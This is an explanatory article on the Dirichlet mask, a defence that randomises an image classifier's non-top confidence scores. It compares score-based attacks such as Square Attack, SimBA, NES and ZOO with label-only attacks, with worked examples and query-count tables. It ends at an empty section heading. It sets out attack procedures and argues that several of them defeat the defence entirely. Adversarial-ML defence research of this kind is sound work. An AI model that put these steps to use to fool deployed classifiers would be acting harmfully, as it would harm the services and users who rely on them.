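# Randomising a classifier's confidence scores with a Dirichlet distribution as a defence against score-based adversarial attacks

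## What can an attacker learn from a classifier's confidence scores?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Many classifiers also return a confidence score for each class. These scores are probabilities that add up to one. In a score-based attack, the attacker changes the picture slightly, submits it, and uses the resulting change in the scores to choose the next alteration, repeating this until the classifier gets the picture wrong. One proposed defence, the Dirichlet mask, returns the true score of the predicted class and splits the remaining probability at random among the other classes. How well this can protect a classifier depends on which scores an attacker needs and what the attacker learns from them.

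### Where the scores come from

A neural network that sorts pictures into K classes ends by computing K numbers, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function converts the logits into scores. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, the score of that class is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, called the top class, and that score is called the top score.

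Suppose a classifier with ten classes is given a photo of a cat, and its logits are 5.886 for "cat", 3.466 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 360 for cat, 32 for dog and 1 for each of the others, which sum to 400. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives scores of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog (the runner-up) and 0.0025 for each of the rest.

The scores sum to 1, so if the cat score falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the other scores must rise by a total of 0.02. Even very small scores are useful to an attacker. An ordinary user has no reason to care whether the score for "truck" is 0.0025 or 0.0030, but an attacker trying to make the classifier answer "truck" can take that 20% rise as a sign that the last change to the picture helped.

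### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, files the making of such inputs under "evasion attacks" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: the attacker leaves the training of the model alone and tampers only with what goes into it afterwards. (The draft successor that NIST (2026) put out for comment in November concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions by itself, so the 2025 edition is still the better guide to image classifiers.)

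*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) formally defines an adversarial example, using a limit ε to specify how slight the alteration must be. An altered picture x̂ is an adversarial example for a picture x of class y if the classifier's top class on x̂ is not y, the distance between x̂ and x is at most ε, and x̂ is still a valid picture, with every colour value between 0 and 1.

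Different ways of measuring that distance allow quite different pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photos in ten classes, can serve as an example. Each photo has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

- The largest change (ℓ∞) caps how far any one of those numbers may move. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, set the cap at 0.05 in their main tests, about 13 of the 255 steps of a colour value.
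- The total change (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their limit for CIFAR-10 was 1. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 0.05 would come to 2.77 and break it, while a single colour value may swing all the way from 0 to 1.
- The number of altered pixels (ℓ0) ignores how much each pixel changes. They allowed 10 pixels out of 1,024 in one test and 30 in another.

An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). With the cat photo, an untargeted attacker can accept "dog", which already has a score of 0.08, while a targeted attacker who wants "truck" has to raise a score that starts at 0.0025.

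### How much the attacker gets to see

An attacker with full access to the model, which NIST calls white-box access, knows its architecture and parameters and can calculate directly how each colour value in an image affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the model returns confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the predicted label.

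That division is a bit coarse for a defence that treats the top score differently from the others. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, distinguishes replies that contain all the scores from those that contain only the k highest. For the cat photo, the attacker would see all ten scores in the first case, "cat, 0.90" in the second if k is one, and just "cat" from a label-only service.

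A top score and a label give an attacker more information than a label alone, but the extra information can be hard to use. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks with only the top score available and up to 100,000 queries per attack. Their adaptation of Square Attack, a leading score-based method, clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for this setting, but a label-only attack that ignored the score mostly did better still. They suspect that top-score attacks are held back by a technical difficulty as well as a lack of research, since adapting the best methods from better-studied settings isn't enough, and they see a lot of room for improvement. We can infer little from this result about untargeted attacks, where the attacker starts from a correctly classified picture and can watch the top score fall.

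The papers differ on what real services return, though their accounts can be true of different products. Suya and colleagues say that most services give scores for a few likely classes. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, say that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only the label.

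A transfer attack can work without any feedback from the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses full access to it to make adversarial examples, and submits them to the target in the hope that they work there too. They often do, because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Some attackers query the target to train the substitute, but others never query it before the final attempt.

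### The two objectives attackers use most

A score-based attacker needs to reduce the returned vector to one number, an objective, to compare altered images. A common objective is the margin loss, which for an untargeted attack is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. While the classifier is right, this is the top score minus the second-highest. The attacker tries to lower the margin loss, and once it drops below zero, the predicted label has changed.

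The other common objective is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a single score. An untargeted attacker tries to lower the true class's score by maximising its cross-entropy, while a targeted attacker tries to raise the target class's score by minimising its cross-entropy. Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack uses the margin loss for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy on the target class for targeted ones.

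On the example vector, with "truck" as the target, the objectives come out as follows.

| Attack | Objective | Entries that set its value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Margin loss: cat minus highest other score | 0.90 and 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy: −ln(cat) | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Targeted | Margin loss: highest other score minus truck | 0.90 and 0.0025 | 0.8975 |
| Targeted | Cross-entropy: −ln(truck) | 0.0025 | 5.99 |

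The second row differs from the others. Untargeted cross-entropy depends only on the true class's score, so the attacker could ignore the other nine scores. The untargeted margin loss also depends on the highest score among the other nine classes, so the attacker has to compare all nine to find it.

The same step can therefore improve one objective but not the other. Suppose a small change to the photo raises dog's score from 0.08 to 0.09, with the whole increase taken from the eight minor classes. The margin loss falls from 0.82 to 0.81, but the cross-entropy doesn't change. Cross-entropy also has no fixed value at which the predicted label changes. With ten classes, cat can lose the top position at a score just under 0.5 if dog has nearly all the rest, or keep it at barely over 0.1 if the rest is spread evenly. An attacker who uses cross-entropy therefore has to check the predicted label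 to know when to stop.

### Why scores make an attack cheap

The usual attack is a loop, which *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) sets out. Starting from the clean picture, the attacker generates a slightly different candidate within the size limit and queries the classifier. If the margin loss is lower than before, the attacker keeps the candidate, and otherwise discards it. The attacker repeats this until the loss falls below zero or the query budget, the number of queries allowed per picture, runs out. Attacks differ in how they generate candidates, and some first use several queries to estimate a good direction.

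Suppose one candidate moves the scores for cat from 0.90 to 0.89 and for dog from 0.08 to 0.09. The margin loss drops from 0.82 to 0.80, so the attacker keeps the change, even though the label is still "cat". An attacker who could see only the label would have learned from the same query just that the attack hadn't succeeded yet.

Xu and colleagues explain that a label typically changes only when the picture moves across or near the boundary between two classes, so a label-only attack has to search that narrow region. Such attacks usually start from a heavily distorted picture that the classifier already gets wrong, then shrink the distortion while keeping the error. Many of them use binary search to find how far away the boundary lies in a given direction, which takes about ten queries to reach a precision of one part in a thousand, whereas a score-based attacker gets a usable number from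 every reply.

Dashtbani and colleagues give recent figures for how many queries score-based attacks need against undefended models. They attacked three classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The attacks could change any colour value by at most 0.05, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images that end up misclassified within these limits, followed by the average number of queries.

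| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% / 115 | 100% / 261 | 100% / 119 | 100% / 74 |
| SignHunter | 100% / 213 | 100% / 274 | 100% / 282 | 100% / 314 |
| Bandit | 100% / 213 | 100% / 338 | 100% / 210 | 99.6% / 428 |
| NES | 99.5% / 347 | 99.0% / 548 | 100% / 395 | 99.3% / 1,406 |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6% / 371 | 85.3% / 497 | 97.7% / 396 | 79.2% / 1,615 |

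Square Attack succeeded on every image it attacked, and on ResNet-18 it used about one per cent of its budget on average. The classifiers were otherwise accurate, with the three CIFAR-10 models correctly labelling between 91.8% and 96.2% of ordinary test images.

The averages cover successful attacks only. This hardly matters for the rows with success rates at or near 100%, but in general an attack that succeeds quickly on the easy images and fails on all the others can have a very low average query count, so the average should be read alongside the success rate. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 29 query-based attacks, also reports the median number of queries.

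The limit on the size of the change also strongly affects how many queries an attack needs. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the limit to 0.1, Square Attack needed only about 20 queries on ResNet-18. Under their limit on total change, it needed 830 queries and succeeded on 97.8% of images. A specialised attack called BruSLeAttack, allowed to alter only 10 pixels, succeeded on 99.1% of images after 98 queries on average.

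Label-only attacks have generally needed far more queries than score-based ones. Dashtbani and colleagues report thousands of queries for label-only attacks and dozens for score-based attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the label-only figure at up to tens of thousands, many of them highly similar, which a service monitoring its queries could detect. Sign-OPT, a label-only method, typically tries 200 random directions before its first update, which already takes more queries than Square Attack needs for a complete attack on three of the four models above.

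But the gap seems to be closing. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that picks a better starting direction from the image's frequency patterns, without using any queries. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, particularly on small query budgets. Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries, detected none of the attacks. A defence designed now probably can't rely on label-only attacks needing thousands of queries.

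### Keeping the label and spoiling the signal

If scores make attacks easier, a service could stop returning them, but some users want them. The service could instead alter the scores. Fu and colleagues distinguish two places to do this. A defence can disturb the picture before it reaches the classifier, for instance with random noise, but then the scores change in ways that are hard to predict, and the label may change too. Alternatively, the classifier can process the picture as usual and choose its label, and a separate step can then change the scores before the service returns them. If this step is done carefully, the top class stays the same, so accuracy is unaffected, but the margin loss that the attacker calculates differs from the true one.

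In the example, the step reduced the true margin loss from 0.82 to 0.80, so it was worth keeping. If the service had instead returned scores that put the loss at 0.84 before the step and 0.87 after, the attacker would have discarded it. On another query, the error might lead the attacker to keep a bad step.

Altering the scores does not move the boundaries between classes, so every adversarial example that existed before still gets the wrong label. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence, which alters the outgoing scores, neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks. The same must be true for transfer attacks that don't use the target's scores. An attacker who finds the scores useless can always work from the labels instead, so altering the scores can at most make an attack as difficult as a label-only attack is at the time.

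## What does the Dirichlet mask hide, and what does it leave exact?

The Dirichlet mask works on the outgoing scores, after the classifier has already chosen its label. Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, describe it in a few sentences and test it on classifiers that sort traffic signs into 43 classes. For a classifier with K classes, the procedure is:

1. The classifier processes the picture and computes all K scores as usual.
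2. The service keeps the top class and its score, p, and throws away the other K − 1 scores.
3. It draws a random list D of K − 1 positive numbers that add up to one, using a uniform Dirichlet distribution.
4. It returns the label, the exact score p for the top class, and (1 − p) × D for the other classes.
5. It makes a new draw for every query, even when the same picture comes in twice.

Bakos and colleagues give four reasons for this design. Keeping the top score preserves some fidelity to the model's real output. Dirichlet draws sum to one, so the reply is still a valid set of probabilities. Equal parameters avoid favouring any particular incorrect class. And the attacker faces scores that change from query to query even when the picture doesn't, while the score of the correct class stays consistent and accurate. (They call the parameters "uniform" without giving a value. The natural reading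 is that every parameter equals 1, and the calculations below assume that.)

The paper describes the mask as preserving the score of the "correct" class, but a deployed service can identify only the predicted class. The difference hardly matters in the experiment, where each attack starts from a correctly classified picture and stops at the first error, but it does matter in a real service. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the mask returns the exact score for "dog" and a random one for "cat". An attacker who wants the label "truck" sees its exact score only once "truck" has become the top class, when the attack has already succeeded.

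### What a Dirichlet distribution is

A Dirichlet distribution describes random ways of dividing a whole into a fixed number of shares. One draw produces the complete list of shares, which are positive and add up to one. With m shares, the distribution has m positive parameters, α₁ to α_m, and the probability density of a particular split x₁, …, x_m is proportional to

x₁^(α₁ − 1) × x₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × x_m^(α_m − 1)

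If every parameter is 1, every exponent is zero and the density is the same for every split. This is the uniform Dirichlet distribution. For the mask, m = K − 1.

An easy way to make such a draw is to cut a stick of length 1 at m − 1 random points and use the lengths of the m pieces as the shares. Another way is to draw m independent numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and divide each by their sum. *On the probability of forming polygons from a broken stick* (Verreault, 2021) traces this second method to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi.

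"Uniform" here doesn't mean that the shares come out equal. Each class gets 1/m on average, but any single draw tends to be quite lopsided. Sosnovskiy (2015), in *On financial applications of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet distribution*, gives the averages for a stick broken into three: the largest piece takes 61.1%, the middle one 27.8% and the smallest 11.1%. In general, the largest of m shares has the mean

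(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) / m

*The Broken Stick Project* (CrowdMath, 2018), a report from an online research project for high-school students, has a short proof. Sort the shares from largest to smallest and take the gaps between neighbours, counting the smallest share itself as the last gap. The first gap is part of the largest share only, the second is part of the two largest, and so on. Since the shares sum to one, the first gap plus twice the second, and so on up to m times the last, must equal one. These m terms are a uniformly random split of one, so each has mean 1/m and the k-th gap has mean 1/(km). The largest share is the sum of all the gaps, so adding their means gives the formula.

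With ten classes there are nine random shares, which average 0.111, and the largest averages 0.314, nearly three times as much. With the 43 traffic-sign classes there are 42 shares, which average 0.024, and the largest averages 0.103. CrowdMath's variance formula gives a standard deviation for the largest share of about 0.085 with ten classes and 0.026 with 43.

### Two masked replies to the same picture

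For the cat photo from before, the mask keeps the top score of 0.90 and divides the remaining 0.10. Suppose the eight random cuts fall at 0.04, 0.15, 0.17, 0.38, 0.45, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.97. The nine pieces have lengths 0.04, 0.11, 0.02, 0.21, 0.07, 0.30, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.03, and multiplying each by 0.10 gives the scores in the third column below. The last column shows a second draw for the same photo.

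| Class | True score | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9000 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| airplane | 0.0025 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| automobile | 0.0025 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| bird | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| deer | 0.0025 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| dog | 0.0800 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| frog | 0.0025 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| horse | 0.0025 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| ship | 0.0025 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| truck | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

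In the first reply, the runner-up is "frog", and "dog" has dropped to sixth among the nine. In the second, "dog" is the runner-up again, but only by chance. The score for "truck" has gone up fourfold, although the photo is unchanged. The margin loss is 0.870 in the first reply and 0.876 in the second, while the true value is 0.82. Untargeted cross-entropy, which uses only the cat score, is 0.105 in every reply.

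### Why the mask reveals as much as the top score alone

The masked reply consists of the label, the top score p, and the random scores (1 − p) × D. The label and p depend on the picture, but D comes from a random number generator that never receives the picture or any of the true scores. The random scores therefore add no information about the picture beyond the label and p.

Suppose a second service runs the same classifier but returns only the top label and its score, such as "cat, 0.90". A customer of that service can draw nine shares from a uniform Dirichlet distribution and multiply them by the remaining 0.10. The result has exactly the same probability distribution as a reply from the masked service. A customer of the masked service can delete the nine random scores to get the second service's reply. Any attack that works against one service therefore works against the other, with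 the same number of queries and the same chance of success. This holds even when each query depends on earlier replies, because each draw is independent of the previous ones.

The same principle appears in the theory of data privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that similar secrets produce statistically similar outputs. Gohari, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Dirichlet Mechanism for Differential Privacy on the Unit Simplex* that post-processing, meaning anything done to the output afterwards, can't weaken this guarantee. Adding random scores to a label and a top score is post-processing in this sense, so it leaks nothing new, but it doesn't take back what the service has already released. The mask itself has no differential privacy guarantee, since anyone can tell a picture with a top score of 0.90 from one with 0.89 by reading a single reply.

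Averaging replies doesn't help the attacker recover the hidden scores. In the example, each random score has a mean of 0.1/9, or 0.0111, and a standard deviation of 0.0099. Averaging 100 replies would typically put every incorrect class within about 0.001 of 0.0111. "Dog" and "truck" would look the same, even though the true score of one is 32 times that of the other. The average is only a good estimate of (1 − p)/m, which the attacker could have calculated exactly from a single reply. The attacker may still guess that "dog" is the runner-up, but only from knowing that cats look more like dogs than like trucks.

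The mask completely hides the individual scores of the other classes, which is its best property. The main argument against using it is that leaving those scores out hides them just as well. Bakos and colleagues include this simpler option in their experiment, which compares four kinds of reply: the label alone, all the true scores, the masked scores, and the label with only its own score. The last two carry the same information about the picture, so if an attacker does better against one than the other, the reason must be how the attacker handles the random numbers, or chance.

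Unlike missing scores, random scores can mislead an attacker who trusts them. Attack software written for a full set of scores will run unchanged on a masked reply, treating "frog" as the runner-up in one query and "dog" in the next. If the service returned only the top score, the attacker would have to change the software first, and so would have to think about what information is available. Any extra protection from the mask therefore depends on the attacker not knowing about it or not adapting to it.

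### How much the top score still gives away

The mask leaves the top score, p, exact, and so also the total of the other scores, 1 − p. With two classes, that total is a single score, so the mask hides nothing. With more classes, p still limits the highest hidden score. It can't be above p, or it would be the top score, and it can't be above 1 − p, the total of the hidden scores. It also can't be below (1 − p)/m, its value when all m hidden scores are equal.

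For the cat photo, this puts the runner-up between 0.011 and 0.10, and the true margin loss between 0.80 and 0.889. The attacker doesn't know that the exact value is 0.82, but the range is fairly narrow. At a top score of 0.99, the range shrinks to between 0.98 and 0.989. At a top score of 0.40, the margin could be anything from 0 (a tie) to 0.333. The mask therefore hides very little about the margin when the classifier is confident, and much more when the picture is near a boundary between classes.

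The mask completely hides from the attacker any step that leaves p unchanged, such as the earlier one that raised "dog" from 0.08 to 0.09 at the expense of the eight minor classes. A step that lowers the cat score from 0.90 to 0.89 is still as visible as it was without the defence.

### When the scores contradict the label

When p is below 0.5, the procedure can produce a contradictory reply, a defect that Bakos and colleagues don't discuss. The probability left to divide is then larger than p, so a single incorrect class can receive more than p by chance. The reply would then give "cat" as the label but assign the highest score to another class.

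This happens when the largest share exceeds x = p/(1 − p). Verreault gives the formula for that probability, which goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician William Whitworth. With m shares it is

P = m(1 − x)^(m−1) − C(m, 2)(1 − 2x)^(m−1) + C(m, 3)(1 − 3x)^(m−1) − …

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j shares out of m, and the sum stops as soon as jx reaches 1. The first term adds up the chances that each share exceeds x. That counts draws in which two shares exceed x twice, so the second term subtracts them, the third corrects the correction, and so on. For top scores of one third or more, two shares can't both exceed x, and only the first term is left.

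With ten classes and a top score of 0.30, x is 3/7. The first term is 9 × (4/7)⁸, or 0.1023, and the second is less than 0.00001. In about one reply in ten, another class therefore scores higher than the label. The table has the results for other top scores.

| Top score | Contradictions, 10 classes | Contradictions, 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | never | never |
| 0.40 | 0.14% | practically never |
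| 0.30 | 10% | practically never |
| 0.20 | 76% | 0.03% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 1.5% |

More classes make the problem rarer at any given top score, because the random draw spreads the remaining probability more thinly. A classifier that is usually confident will seldom give top scores this low on ordinary pictures. But attacks push pictures towards a tie between two classes for first place, where the top score is at most 0.5 and can be well below that.

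The mask preserves accuracy only for users who read the label field, which always gives the classifier's prediction. Software that picks the class with the highest score, as is very common, sometimes gets a random wrong answer. Attack software can also be misled, because the margin loss it calculates may drop below zero while the label is still "cat".

If a service returned the scores without a separate label, contradictory replies would also make it unclear which score is exact. The attacker could find out by sending the picture again and seeing which score stays the same.

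Other defences that alter scores require the prediction to stay the same. Random Logit Scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, perturbs the scores but preserves the predicted label. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) make this a hard constraint in *MemGuard*, which adds noise to scores to protect the privacy of training data. They argue that even a 1% loss of correct labels may be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

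There are several ways to repair the mask:

- The service can redraw until no random score exceeds p. With ten classes this takes 1.1 draws on average at a top score of 0.30 and about four at 0.20, but roughly 140 at 0.15, so a busy service would want a better sampling method for very uncertain pictures.
- It can swap the largest score into the label's place. Jia and colleagues do this in a simple baseline that they compare with their main method, where the whole set of scores is random to begin with. In the Dirichlet mask, a swap would mean giving up the exact top score in just those replies where the contradiction occurs.
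- It can divide the remainder equally, giving every other class (1 − p)/m. The top score of a K-class classifier is never below 1/K, so an equal share can never exceed it.

Redrawing and equal division use only the label and p, so with either one the reply is still equivalent to returning the top score alone. Equal division needs no random numbers, yet it prevents contradictions and hides the other scores as well as the random version does. The randomness therefore seems to serve no purpose except to confuse attackers who don't expect it.

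### Other ways to set up the randomness

The Dirichlet parameters can also be set to a common value other than 1. As that value rises above 1, the shares cluster around 1/m and the reply approaches equal division. If it is below 1, most of the remainder tends to go to one or two randomly chosen classes. With ten classes and a top score of 0.40, about 53% of replies contradict the label when the parameters are 0.1, compared with 0.14% when they are 1. This practically never happens when they are 10.

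None of these choices changes what a well-informed attacker can learn, because the draw still ignores the true scores. Making the parameters proportional to the true scores does change this. Gohari and colleagues propose such a mechanism for publishing sensitive lists of probabilities, such as the average of several experts' forecasts. They set the parameter for entry i to k × qᵢ, where qᵢ is the entry's true value and k is the total of all the parameters. The random output then has mean qᵢ and variance qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/(k + 1). A larger k brings the output closer to the true value but, as *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also notes, weakens the privacy guarantee.

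For the mask, qᵢ would be a class's true share of the remainder. In the cat example, "dog" has 0.08 of the remaining 0.10, a share of 0.80. The table compares the settings for "dog" alone.

| Parameters | Mean share for "dog" | Standard deviation | What averaging recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.228 | Nothing about the true share |
| All equal to 1 (the mask) | 0.111 | 0.099 | Nothing about the true share |
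| All equal to 10 | 0.111 | 0.033 | Nothing about the true share |
| Proportional to true scores, total 10 | 0.800 | 0.121 | The true share |

The proportional version is better for honest users, since "dog" will usually come out as the runner-up. But because its mean is correct, an attacker who can repeat a query can average out the noise. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so estimating a true share q with standard error e takes q(1 − q)/[(k + 1)e²] replies, where k is the total parameter. For a true share of 0.5, a total parameter of 10 and an error of 0.01, that is 0.25/(11 × 0.0001), or about 227 replies. This is a lot if the attacker has to do it at every step, since Square Attack needed only 115 queries on average for a complete attack on an undefended ResNet-18. It slows the attack but doesn't prevent it, and an attacker who can tolerate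 an error of 0.05 needs only about nine replies.

A service could respond by giving the same picture the same random draw every time. Jia and colleagues do this and call it "one-time randomness". Their defence returns either the true scores or one particular altered version, with a probability that an attacker can calculate from the two. If it chose afresh for every query, the attacker could send the same input many times, count how often each version came back, and work out which was true. To prevent this, the service rounds each number in the input, turns the result into a short scrambled code called a hash, and uses the hash to start its random number generator. Identical inputs then get identical replies, and the rounding is meant to stop a tiny change to the input from producing a new draw.

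Fixing the draw for each picture adds no secrecy to the uniform mask, because an attacker learns nothing from repeated replies anyway. It would make the service less odd to use, since the same picture would no longer get a different runner-up each time. It matters much more for the proportional mask, because it stops the attacker from averaging replies to the same picture. The attacker can still average over many slightly different pictures, as long as the differences are big enough to survive the rounding and small enough to leave the true scores nearly unchanged.

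The hash also needs a secret key if the draw depends on the true scores. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the hash function and the random number generator, and their two-version scheme is designed to work even then. A proportional Dirichlet draw probably wouldn't, because an attacker who could reproduce the random numbers might work backwards from one reply to the parameters, and from those to the true scores. With the uniform mask, the same attacker could reconstruct D exactly and still know only the label and p.

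## Which score-based attacks does the mask disturb?

The mask returns the top score unchanged and replaces all the others, so its effect on an attack depends on which scores the attack uses. Published attacks differ a lot in which scores they use, and several use only one.

Bakos and colleagues tested the mask only against a learning attacker of their own. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) doesn't mention the mask in its review of earlier work, and neither does another recent paper on score-altering defences, by Dashtbani and colleagues. The effects below are therefore predictions from the attacks' algorithms and the mask's mathematics. They assume the attacker runs each attack as published and doesn't know about the mask.

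### Estimating a gradient from score differences

The gradient of an objective says, for every colour value in a picture, how fast the objective changes when that value changes. A black-box attacker can't calculate it but can estimate it from pairs of queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, do this for one colour value at a time:

1. Pick a colour value at random.
2. Query the picture with that value raised by 0.0001, then with it lowered by 0.0001.
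3. Subtract the second objective from the first and divide by 0.0002, which gives the estimated slope.
4. Move the colour value in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeat.

A complete gradient for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries. ZOO instead updates 128 colour values at a time.

The natural evolution strategies (NES) attack changes all the colour values at once. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) query 50 noisy copies of the picture per step, in pairs with opposite noise. They multiply each noise pattern by the score it produced and add up the results, so patterns that raised the score count for more. The attack then moves every colour value by a fixed amount in the direction the sum indicates, and trims any change that exceeds the size limit.

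Bandits saves queries by keeping a running estimate of the gradient, which it corrects with two queries per step. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) found that the gradients at successive steps of an attack are very similar, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. On an ImageNet classifier, with a limit of 10,000 queries, Bandits failed on 4.6% of pictures, compared with 22.2% for NES.

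### Keeping a step if the objective improves

Random search doesn't estimate slopes and relies on the keep-or-discard loop described earlier. The simplest version is SimBA, from Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*:

1. Pick a direction from a fixed list, without reusing any. A direction can be a single colour value or a wave pattern across the whole picture.
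2. Add a small step in that direction and query. If the true class's score has fallen, keep the step.
3. If it hasn't, subtract the step instead and query again. Keep that if the score has fallen.
4. If neither helps, drop the direction and pick another.

One of the two signs usually works, and SimBA needs only 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, makes much bigger changes. The version that limits how much any colour value can change starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour raised or lowered by the full limit. Every later candidate recolours one randomly placed square, again using the full limit. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, going from 7 by 7 pixels to 3 by 3 after 200 queries on a CIFAR-10 picture with the published settings. The attack keeps a candidate if its loss is the lowest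 so far.

Bakos and colleagues cite the one-pixel attack as evidence that changing a single pixel can fool a good classifier. The attack uses an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate pixels, each with a position and a colour, and combines them to make new ones. A new candidate replaces its parent if it gets a better score.

### Which scores each attack uses

| Attack | Scores used, untargeted | Scores used, targeted |
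|---|---|---|
| ZOO | True class and highest other class | Target class and highest other class |
| NES | True class | Target class |
| NES, partial-information version | No untargeted version in the paper | Target class, while it is the top class |
| Bandits | True class, if the loss is cross-entropy | No targeted version in the paper |
| SimBA | True class | Target class |
| Square Attack | True class and highest other class | Target class |
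| One-pixel attack (usual implementations) | True class | Target class |

Ilyas and colleagues published NES as a targeted attack. The untargeted NES entry follows *NATTACK* (2019), which restates the method as minimising the true class's score. The Bandits paper says only that the attack maximises a "classification loss" for the true class. This loss is usually cross-entropy, but the method would work with others.

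Later papers don't always keep the attacks' original objectives. Javeri and colleagues describe the margin loss as widely used in score-based attacks and cite the NES paper as an example, although that paper's algorithm uses a single class's probability. Dashtbani and colleagues also write their objectives as margin losses, but call them representative rather than exhaustive. The difference matters when testing the mask, because NES with cross-entropy and NES with the margin loss are different attacks on a masked classifier, and the mask has no effect on the cross-entropy version.

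### Attacks that still get an exact signal

While the classifier is still right, the true class is the top class, so the mask returns its score unchanged. An untargeted attack that uses only this score gets the same numbers from a masked classifier as from an unmasked one, query for query. With the same random choices it would build the same adversarial example. The mask starts to randomise the true class's score only once another class has taken first place, and by then the attack has succeeded. (Attack software that ignores the label could still stop too early on a contradictory reply.)

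This covers SimBA, any untargeted attack that uses cross-entropy, and the untargeted forms of NES and the one-pixel attack. SimBA's published results should therefore hold for a masked classifier. Guo and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using 1,665 queries on average. They also attacked Google's commercial image-labelling service, which returned scores only for its top labels. They tried to remove the original top three labels from the list by lowering the highest of their scores, and succeeded on about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries.

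For attacks of this kind, the mask provides no protection at all.

### How much noise the margin loss picks up

Square Attack and ZOO also need the highest score among the other classes, which the mask makes up. If M is the largest of the random shares, the attacker calculates

masked margin = p − (1 − p) × M

With ten classes, M has a mean of 0.314 and a standard deviation of 0.085, so the masked margin is 1.314p − 0.314 on average, with noise of about 0.085 × (1 − p). This average depends only on p and falls as p falls. The mask therefore turns the margin loss into a noisy measure of the top score, but doesn't send the attacker in a wrong direction.

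For the cat photo, with a top score of 0.90, the noise is 0.0085. Suppose a step lowers the top score to 0.89. The masked margin falls by 0.0131 on average, but each of the two replies has its own noise, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(0.0085² + 0.0094²) = 0.0126

The improvement is only slightly larger than the noise. If the noise is roughly normal, then about 15% of the time the margin will appear to rise and the attacker will reject a good step.

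A top score of 0.60 leaves four times as much probability to divide, so the noise is four times as large. A step from 0.60 to 0.59 looks like a step in the wrong direction about 39% of the time. The noise therefore grows as the attack gets closer to succeeding. The table shows the same calculation for other top scores and for classifiers with more classes.

| Change in top score | Misjudged, 10 classes | Misjudged, 43 classes | Misjudged, 1,000 classes |
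|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.89 | 15% | 0.2% | practically never |
| 0.80 to 0.79 | 30% | 7% | practically never |
| 0.70 to 0.69 | 36% | 16% | practically never |
| 0.60 to 0.59 | 39% | 23% | practically never |
| 0.50 to 0.49 | 41% | 27% | practically never |

The mask adds much less noise to the plain margin loss when the classifier has many classes, which weakens the defence against attacks that use that loss. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet (last column), the largest share averages only 0.0075, with a standard deviation of 0.0013, so the masked margin is almost the same as the top score. An attack would misjudge even a step from 0.600 to 0.599, a tenth of the size, only about 8% of the time.

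However many classes there are, the attacker still can't detect when a step raises "dog" without lowering p, and can only accept or reject that step by chance.

### What the errors do to Square Attack

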